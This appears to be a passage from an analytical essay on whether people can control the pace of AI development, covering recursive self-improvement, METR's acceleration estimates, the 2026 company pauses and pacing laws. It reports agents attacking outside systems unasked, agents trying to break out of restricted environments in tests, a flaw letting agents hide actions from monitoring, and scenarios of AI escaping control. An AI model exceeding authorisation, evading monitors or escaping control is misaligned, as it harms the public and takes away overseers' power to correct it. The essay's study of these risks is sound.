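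Experiments on human reviewers give a better idea of whether people would catch mistakes in such work. In a 2023 experiment, researchers asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from about 82% to about 45%. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2023. In another experiment that year, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on business problems. On a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

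More accurate AI would make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers might check it less. Both experiments had a known right answer, so researchers could tell when people had gone wrong. Officials deciding which research to fund may not know for decades, if ever, which choice would have been best.

### Advisers for each side

AI advisers could make agreements much easier to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could find deals that nobody has noticed, help the parties keep their promises, and check compliance without exposing secrets. They point out that all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but find a ban on them very hard to verify. If AI could tell an anthrax laboratory from a vaccine laboratory without revealing what else was inside, a ban would be much easier to enforce.

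The same abilities could help a country cheat. An obedient adviser could look for gaps in the inspections and calculate how large a lead a secret programme would bring. Advisers could make a race more or less likely, depending partly on whether AI improves detection faster than concealment. None of the experiments above tested this. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that developers could build advisers that refuse to serve a politician's narrow self-interest. That might help, but such an adviser would no longer simply be following its user's instructions.

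People who think alignment is enough should be less confident if users went ahead with a harmful race even after capable assistants had correctly warned them about it and offered them a workable agreement. The evidence would be stronger if real AI developers raced after their own systems had advised them to slow down together.

The case for treating the wider loss of control as a separate risk would be weaker if large groups of assistants, each told only to serve its own user, regularly made agreements and kept them even when they could gain by cheating. The assistants would have to devise the enforcement themselves, without researchers building it into the game. Rehm's agents came closest by writing their own laws, but when there were too few fish for everyone, they failed in 39 of 40 standard runs.

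## Whether people can still set the pace of AI development

The fishery in Rehm's experiment followed the same rules however long the agents took to pass a law. AI, by contrast, keeps improving while governments and developers negotiate, and AI systems now do part of the work of improving it. If this makes progress fast enough, people could lose control over its pace by responding too late, even if every AI system follows instructions.

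### How AI research could speed itself up

AI systems can write code, design experiments and analyse results for the companies that develop them. The better systems that result can then help build the next ones, which is the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop can work without any AI rewriting itself. It can include people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, as long as each round's improvements add to the capacity for the next.

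Suppose AI does all the research at a company that buys no more computers. Two numbers then determine whether progress accelerates without further human input:

- *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles.
- *e* measures how much more research the company gets from better software. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies its research by 2^e, so if the same computers can then do twice as much research, *e* is 1. If they can do only 1.4 times as much, *e* is about 0.5.

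Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the company also does 2^e times as much research per month. Therefore:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − e)

Each doubling is faster than the last if *r* × *e* is greater than 1. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and *e* is 1. If *r* is 2, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If *r* is 1, they take 12 months each, and if *r* is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96. When *r* is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the loop down before then.

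*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several such loops at once. It finds that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%, so *r* and *e* are elasticities. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

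A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose people and new computers keep adding to research at a steady rate, and let *p* stand for r × e. Every 1% of progress that comes from outside the loop leads to a further p%, which leads to a further p²%, and so on. If *p* is below 1, this adds up to:

pace with the loop ÷ pace without it = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

Once the loop has taken full effect, a *p* of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.75 quadruples it, and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. People could therefore face ten times the former pace without the self-sustaining acceleration that most of the debate is about.

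The threshold still matters for control. If *p* is below 1, progress slows when people stop adding researchers and computers. If it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on existing computers, and anyone who wants to slow it has to restrict what those computers do.

### What could hold the loop back

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent warning about this loop. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity. They point out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel.

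Millions of extra researchers would not necessarily make research a thousand times faster. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists four factors discussed by Chan and colleagues that could limit the speedup: limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

**Computing hardware.** AI systems that do research need computers to run on and more for their experiments. If they all have to share the same machines, better software increases research by less, which lowers *e*. With an *r* of 1.5 and an *e* of 0.5, *p* is 0.75, and each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last. More hardware would help, but companies have to manufacture chips and build data centres first. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, this is why Chan and colleagues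 concentrate on software, which developers can improve more quickly.

**Hard-to-automate work.** If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would be at most ten times as fast. The remaining work might include deciding which research goals are worth pursuing, which Anthropic distinguishes from carrying out an experiment that people have defined. The limit on speed could rise quite suddenly, because automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating the first few. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% would raise the limit from ten times the usual speed to a hundred.

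The formula already accounts for diminishing returns, as a low *r*. Training time sets a separate limit. If a company needs three months to train a model and uses each model to develop the next, it can produce at most four generations a year, however good its researchers are. It could avoid this limit by improving models in smaller steps or shortening its training runs.

Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome these brakes. But they call the evidence mixed and sometimes indirect, and they don't claim that an intelligence explosion is inevitable or has begun.

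### How far research has sped up

Researchers who see the same AI tools in use can interpret them differently. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that AI's growing role looks to some observers like the early stages of Good's loop and to others like an ordinary improvement in tools, such as the change from paper to spreadsheets.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in early 2026. Leading means doing the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so their errors could affect the trend. Even if accurate, the figure doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only about 35% faster. But AI can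 also help people with the other 74%, which would make the speedup larger.

The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Stan (2026), in *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion*, reports that the share at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026, but nobody has suggested that the company's overall progress increased by nearly as much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that greater AI participation in research generally doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

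Asking researchers how much AI helps them is also unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case Anthropic made on this subject in February and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. It criticised the size and framing of a staff survey, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

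METR then spent 12 August to 29 October studying Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It published its findings on 5 November, and Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

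Scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain guess that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

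Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower than METR's. In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, and its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at a factor of at least 1.5. A later document put it at 1.7. METR's figure was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said they were working up to 12 times as fast with the latest internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even a 12-fold speedup in the staff's work is compatible with a much smaller speedup for the company. If staff spent 55% of the time needed for a typical advance on their own tasks and the rest waiting, for example for training runs, doing those tasks 12 times as fast would only double the overall pace.

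METR's estimate is better evidence than the earlier figures, because outsiders made it with access to internal data. It still has several weaknesses:

- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate progress on work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that AI might improve at research benchmarks without improving at tasks that are valuable in the wider economy.
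- Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent increase look larger.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.
- It covers one company.

METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more information. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Most of the speedup comes from AI assisting people.

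Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* shortly before METR published its findings. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. If strength here means the same as *p*, then *p* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should be speeding up progress by only about 11% to 25%. METR's best guess implies a speedup of about 70%, which corresponds to a *p* of roughly 0.4. Both estimates put the loop below the self-sustaining threshold, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

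The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. METR's findings are among the reasons he cites, so his change of mind suggests that people find them persuasive, but it is not independent evidence that they are right.

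### What happens while people decide

The faster a technology develops, the more it changes while people are making decisions about it. Suppose a law takes two years to go from first draft to enforcement, and an outside inspection takes 11 weeks, about as long as METR spent on Anthropic's data. The table shows how much progress would occur during each period, expressed as the time it would have taken at the former rate.

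| Pace compared with the former rate | During the two-year law | During the 11-week inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years | 11 weeks |
| 2 times | 4 years | 22 weeks |
| 4 times | 8 years | 44 weeks |
| 10 times | 20 years | 110 weeks |

OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. A law written for the AI of that year and never revised would hardly cover the agents that, by 2026, can write software or break into computers. If AI progressed four times as fast as it did over those eight years, legislators would face a similar gap after an ordinary two-year delay.

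The example leaves out some things that help people keep up. Legislators can revise a bill as they go, or give an agency the power to write detailed rules faster than a parliament can. New capabilities also take time to spread, so eight years of progress in a company's laboratory does not immediately bring eight years of change to everyone else's life. And, as AI Impacts pointed out, people may react faster with AI's help. They would keep pace only if their reactions sped up as much as the technology did.

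People can't respond to a change until they notice it, and with AI research this has taken a long time. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, but the public learned of its estimate 13 months later. At 1.9 times the former pace, 13 months brings about as much progress as two years did before. Anthropic had published a risk report in August, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still have argued that the rate of progress had hardly changed.

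Companies also have a reason to keep such information private. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company removed so much from METR's findings partly because the details were commercially sensitive. He also feared providing "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason might be sincere. Regulators need to know why progress is accelerating, but if rivals find out too, the race may speed up.

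Automation can make it harder to notice problems even inside a company. *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), an article on the Greek news site InfoCom, reports a warning from Chan and colleagues that people who withdraw from the research process may lose both the chance to spot problems and the skill to fix them. The officials in case C, who approve whatever an AI system recommends, lose their judgement in much the same way. But a company that has to retrain its engineers before it can understand a problem will also respond later than if they had kept doing the work.

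Early action is therefore more useful than late action, and the difference grows as AI development speeds up. Chan and colleagues write, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Intervention might still be physically possible, since someone could switch off the computers, but a modest measure may no longer be enough by the time people establish whether anything unusual is happening.

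### Which dangers would remain if AI obeyed

Chan and colleagues describe three risks of an intelligence explosion, and only one of them requires AI systems to misbehave.

Change could arrive faster than society can adapt. Examples include AI-enabled pandemics, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and large-scale disruption of work. An AI-enabled pandemic requires someone to misuse AI, but a profession could lose most of its work in two years rather than twenty without any misuse. In both cases, the AI systems can do exactly what their users ask. The harm depends on whether vaccines, software repairs and retraining are ready in time.

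If automated research has little or no human oversight, superintelligent systems might also escape human control irreversibly and act to marginalise humanity. This would be misbehaviour, as in case A, but on the largest scale. Faster progress makes it more likely because developers have less time to examine each model before using it to build the next.

Finally, small leads could become decisive. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and then starts progressing ten times as fast. Until the rival speeds up too, the leader makes as much progress every six months as it used to make in five years. Chan and colleagues worry that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict, and that an actual lead could severely weaken the checks and balances between states, companies and branches of government. The owner in case D might get into that position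 through such a lead, which an obedient superintelligence would make more useful.

Solving alignment would largely remove the risk of escape, but the other two risks would remain. Alignment might reduce them, for example if AI systems helped to develop vaccines or refused to help with a coup. It might also make the leader's position more secure. Chan and colleagues therefore support the view that control over the pace of progress is a separate problem, although they argue only that the three risks could occur and don't measure how likely they are.

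In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for slowing down, one about the speed of progress and the other about AI misbehaviour. He says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His other reason is an incident in July in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a more capable group with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

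Unlike the July incident, faster progress is not itself misbehaviour, but Amodei worries about it mainly because it could outrun people's ability "to understand and control these systems". On this account, the pace is dangerous largely because it makes misbehaviour harder to prevent. If alignment were certain to keep up, this concern would lose most of its force, but the first and third risks described by Chan and colleagues would largely remain. Amodei also says society needs more time for public deliberation about how to use AI, which would be true even if every system were obedient.

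The two reasons also strengthen each other. A group of misaligned agents does less harm if it isn't very capable, and fast progress in capabilities gives developers less time to correct the agents before they become very capable. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on developers using the extra time well. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

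### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, which is the most direct evidence about whether anyone can still slow AI development. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. The Russian magazine Профиль, in *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company continued smaller runs to test its models' behaviour and new safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run went ahead on 28 August.

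A wider pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says that during the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It says the agents found previously unknown flaws, and that it repaired these and tightened its network restrictions before resuming.

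*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic took a more limited step, halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its announcement *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies acted after tests or incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what people had authorised.

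| What stopped | Who decided | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No new date in the September report |
| Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments |

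The companies made these decisions alone, without a government order, and could end the pauses whenever they judged their safeguards good enough. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, and InfoCom reports that Trump told the United Nations the United States would completely reject any "globalist" plan for controlling AI.

Outsiders could not easily check that judgement. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

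Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival in these events, did not stop when OpenAI did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. Anthropic's own pause may have slowed some of this work, but METR found that Anthropic was still progressing at about twice its former rate in October. It is harder to say how much OpenAI's pauses slowed its own progress, because METR's estimate doesn't cover OpenAI.

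Pauses this short would make little difference to the overall pace in any case. If a company working at twice its former pace stopped all progress for 25 days, roughly the length of OpenAI's two pauses combined, it would still make about 1.86 years' worth of progress at its former pace that year, instead of 2. A permanent reduction in the computing power available for research might matter more. OpenAI estimates that its stronger monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If that power were all taken from research, the slowdown would continue after the pause had ended.

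The pauses do show that companies can still control their own training. In the earlier example, Alder and Birch never slowed down alone, because falling behind was worse for them than racing, but OpenAI did, at least for a few weeks. One likely reason is that a short delay sets a company back much less than a permanent one. Another is that unreliable agents made continuing less attractive. Unreliable systems had the same effect on Alder and Birch until a new method removed the failures, and OpenAI likewise resumed training once it had repaired the flaws.

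The pauses are therefore much better evidence about control of AI systems than about control over the pace of progress. The companies stopped because their systems might misbehave. If the systems had advanced just as fast but behaved perfectly, the companies would have had none of these reasons to stop, even though new capabilities might still have arrived too quickly for everyone else. This gives some support to the view that the practical problem is misalignment, since misalignment is what has made companies stop. It also supports the opposing view, that the pace of progress is a separate risk, because better alignment would remove the one thing that has recently slowed companies down.

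The response to Amodei's essay is a better test of case B, in which developers race although they would all rather slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Of the three steps Amodei proposes, Anthropic committed by itself only to giving outside evaluators continuing access, which makes its conduct easier to verify but doesn't limit its pace. The steps that would limit the pace depend on other companies and governments. Some forms of coordination between companies are also legally difficult, and Amodei thinks they will need government support.

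Several companies say they want to slow down, but none has committed to doing so alone. This would be consistent with their being trapped in a race, or with their wanting to look responsible without giving anything up. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, so it had reasons both to appear careful and to keep its products ahead. It is also too early to conclude that the call had no effect, because METR's investigation ended less than seven weeks after the essay appeared, and models that Anthropic finished in October were probably well under way by then.

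Anthropic may soon face a decision about the pace of AI development itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages its models' risks, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. McCandlish has promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stands against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic's decision will test whether people can set the pace more clearly than the pauses did, because the company could cross this threshold without any of its agents misbehaving.

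## Whether the two risks need different measures

When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026, two members of Congress replied with different demands. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic can turn off its models and agents, now and in the future, while Ro Khanna wanted a halt to AI that improves itself. Lieu's demand concerns control of a system. The race in case B would continue even if every developer met it, because each developer there already has a working off switch. Khanna's halt concerns the pace of progress and would do little about an agent already in use that ignores its operator, as in case A.

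### What each measure would do

Other proposals overlap more than these two:

| Measure | If AI systems might misbehave | If they all obey, as in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Makes misbehaviour less likely | Doesn't slow the race, and could speed it up |
| Testing and shutdown ability | Help an operator find and stop a dangerous system | Each developer can stop its own systems but has no reason to |
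| Evaluators embedded in companies | Can catch problems that a company missed or hid | Can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down |
| Reporting of research automation | Shows where people are losing oversight | Shows when progress is accelerating |
| Limits on the rate of capability growth | Give developers longer to examine each model | Slow down every developer they bind |
| Verified international agreements | Can set shared safety standards | Let rival countries slow down together |

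Alignment training and off switches do almost nothing about case B, while limits and agreements help with both risks. People who disagree about whether the risks are separate can therefore support the same law, but they may disagree about when to repeal it. Suppose a law stops companies from training more capable models. Someone who worries only about misbehaviour would repeal it once developers could show that their models were aligned. Someone who also worries about pace would ask whether vaccines, software repairs and public institutions were ready too, and might keep the law for years after that.

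Some measures make sense only if obedient AI is also a concern. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects strong economic incentives to let AI run companies, even if the AI does what people intend. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could steer AI development with measures such as prizes, tax incentives and promises to buy a product if someone develops it. These could favour treatments for neglected diseases, for example, without slowing development.

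### How a waiting period could work

Slowing AI development on purpose is now usually called "pacing", as in the Noahpinion blog post *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites the letter in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* but objects that "pacing" could mean many different policies. It would prefer a conditional rule, under which policymakers would decide which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources to other work, such as running existing models and developing new applications.

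Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of models they train and use internally, not only of those they release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies or licensed auditors would test models for dangers to national security, including loss of control.
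- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees.
- Companies could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones for 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- Authorities could halt the training or use of extremely capable models that did not meet safety standards.

Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

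The waiting period affects the loop in which each model helps build the next. The table shows how many generations a company could produce in a year if it couldn't start developing a model until the previous one was available to help.

| Time to develop each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 8.2 | 4 | 3 |
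| 1 week | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year, however quickly AI does the research. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, allows up to 26. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when the loop is fastest. At today's pace the table exaggerates the effect, because the older model can keep helping during the wait.

The wait also doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last, so progress could accelerate even with fewer generations if the improvements became larger. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes a similar objection in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He thinks the proposed periods are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

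A company could also obey the letter of the rule and avoid much of the delay. It could keep training and improving one model and claim it had never produced a new one. It could have the new model write training material for an older model, which would then do the research. Or it could describe its work as safety research, which is hard to separate from other work, since the RLHF that made chatbots more polite also made them much more useful. Embedded evaluators might notice all of this, but they would be less likely to if the company moved the research to a subsidiary in another country, so preventing that would require international agreement.

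### Limits on capability itself

Another option, which Chan and colleagues raise, is to limit how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Their central estimates imply that once AI does all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months, if nothing else held it back. By the same calculation, a cap at twice the initial pace would start to slow progress after nine or ten months, and by month 17 would hold it to a fifth of its unrestricted pace.

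Regulators would need a reliable way to measure the pace before then, and they don't have one. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. If the legal limit were 1.5, the choice of method would determine whether Anthropic was complying or far over the limit.

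Regulators could instead set a fixed level that no company may pass until it meets certain conditions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this in November 2026, using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts each small piece of text, or token, from those before it. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity for several OpenAI models on the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model when it began to solve open mathematics problems.

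If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%. He wants developers to agree on limits that they won't pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. This would slow development, but the condition for lifting the limits concerns misbehaviour, so they would stop slowing anyone once monitoring was good enough, even if society wasn't ready.

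Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with log-perplexity that adds up to 760 over the page. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,100, the first scores 0.76 per token, while the second scores 0.69 and seems to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Scoring models per character would remove this difference, though companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

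A larger problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. This is a strong argument against relying on perplexity alone, and Pachocki proposes combining it with other measurements.

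It is also unclear how much a limit on automated research would slow companies down. METR guessed that AI use accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If both are right, a waiting period would slow Anthropic much more than OpenAI.

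### What current rules would catch

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two developers from the earlier example, follow every current rule in Europe and the United States. Their models never misbehave, and both companies double their pace because neither dares to slow down alone.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, both companies would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. But they can reliably direct, modify and shut down their models, so they could truthfully report that they had this risk under control. In California, they would have no loss-of-control incident to report. California also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but not to slow down when a rival speeds up.

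Chan and colleagues cite both of these, along with New York's RAISE Act, to argue that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators to report. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that rules triggered by public release don't cover risks from automated research at all. For example, Alder could spend months using a model to build its successor before releasing either.

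WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several federal proposals that would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, which Alder and Birch can already do. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That might stop the race at a late stage, but it would be hard to show that any single step posed such a risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban on superintelligence, which would apply to obedient and disobedient systems alike. The ban would stop the race at a certain point but wouldn't control how fast companies got there.

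Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research comes closest to covering case B, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed it. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it called an overall figure above 2 "plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

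Crossing a threshold also doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Companies in case B lack such a lead almost by definition, so the new policy lets Anthropic keep developing in the situation where a binding promise would matter most.

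### Objections to pacing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf argues that the AI industry should not design its own regulation, though he accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. He expects embedded evaluators to fail without government backing, because they will depend on the companies if the companies pay them as much as their own engineers, and will eventually apply for jobs there if they earn a fifth as much. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor before the energy company collapsed.

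METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports part of this objection, since Anthropic could remove non-public evidence from the published version. But according to the report, METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether any findings depended on the removed evidence.

Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf, because they would give evaluators and government agencies legal powers. Amodei also says that self-regulation isn't enough, since one careless company can endanger the public even if the others are careful. But Anthropic may not support a law based on these proposals. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says the company has backed only one federal bill, which did none of the things Amodei now recommends. Bullock suggests drafting a strong bill based on Amodei's essay and seeing whether Anthropic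 supports it.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but, according to Outlook India, thinks research is unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model gives society more time before criminals can misuse it or companies can replace workers with it. But it does not stop the developer from using the model to build a better one, and it could make case D more likely by widening the gap between what the developer can do and what everyone else can.

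There is some evidence against Musk's prediction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says no safety incident prompted this delay, unlike the pauses earlier in the year. But it is using the time mainly to improve security and alignment. One company's delay also may not slow the industry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

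**The US government doesn't want to slow AI.** WLRN reports that Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". Only the US government can make American companies slow down together. Under the working definition, a government that could slow AI but doesn't want to still has control and is choosing not to use it, so its refusal doesn't prove that people have lost control over the pace of progress. If the government wanted to slow down but feared that China would overtake it, that would be case B, with countries in place of companies.

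A government that opposes slowing down could still prepare in case it changes its mind. Chan and colleagues recommend developing the tools to verify an agreement before anyone needs one. Better reporting would not slow progress either, and it would help a government find out whether its current policy is mistaken.

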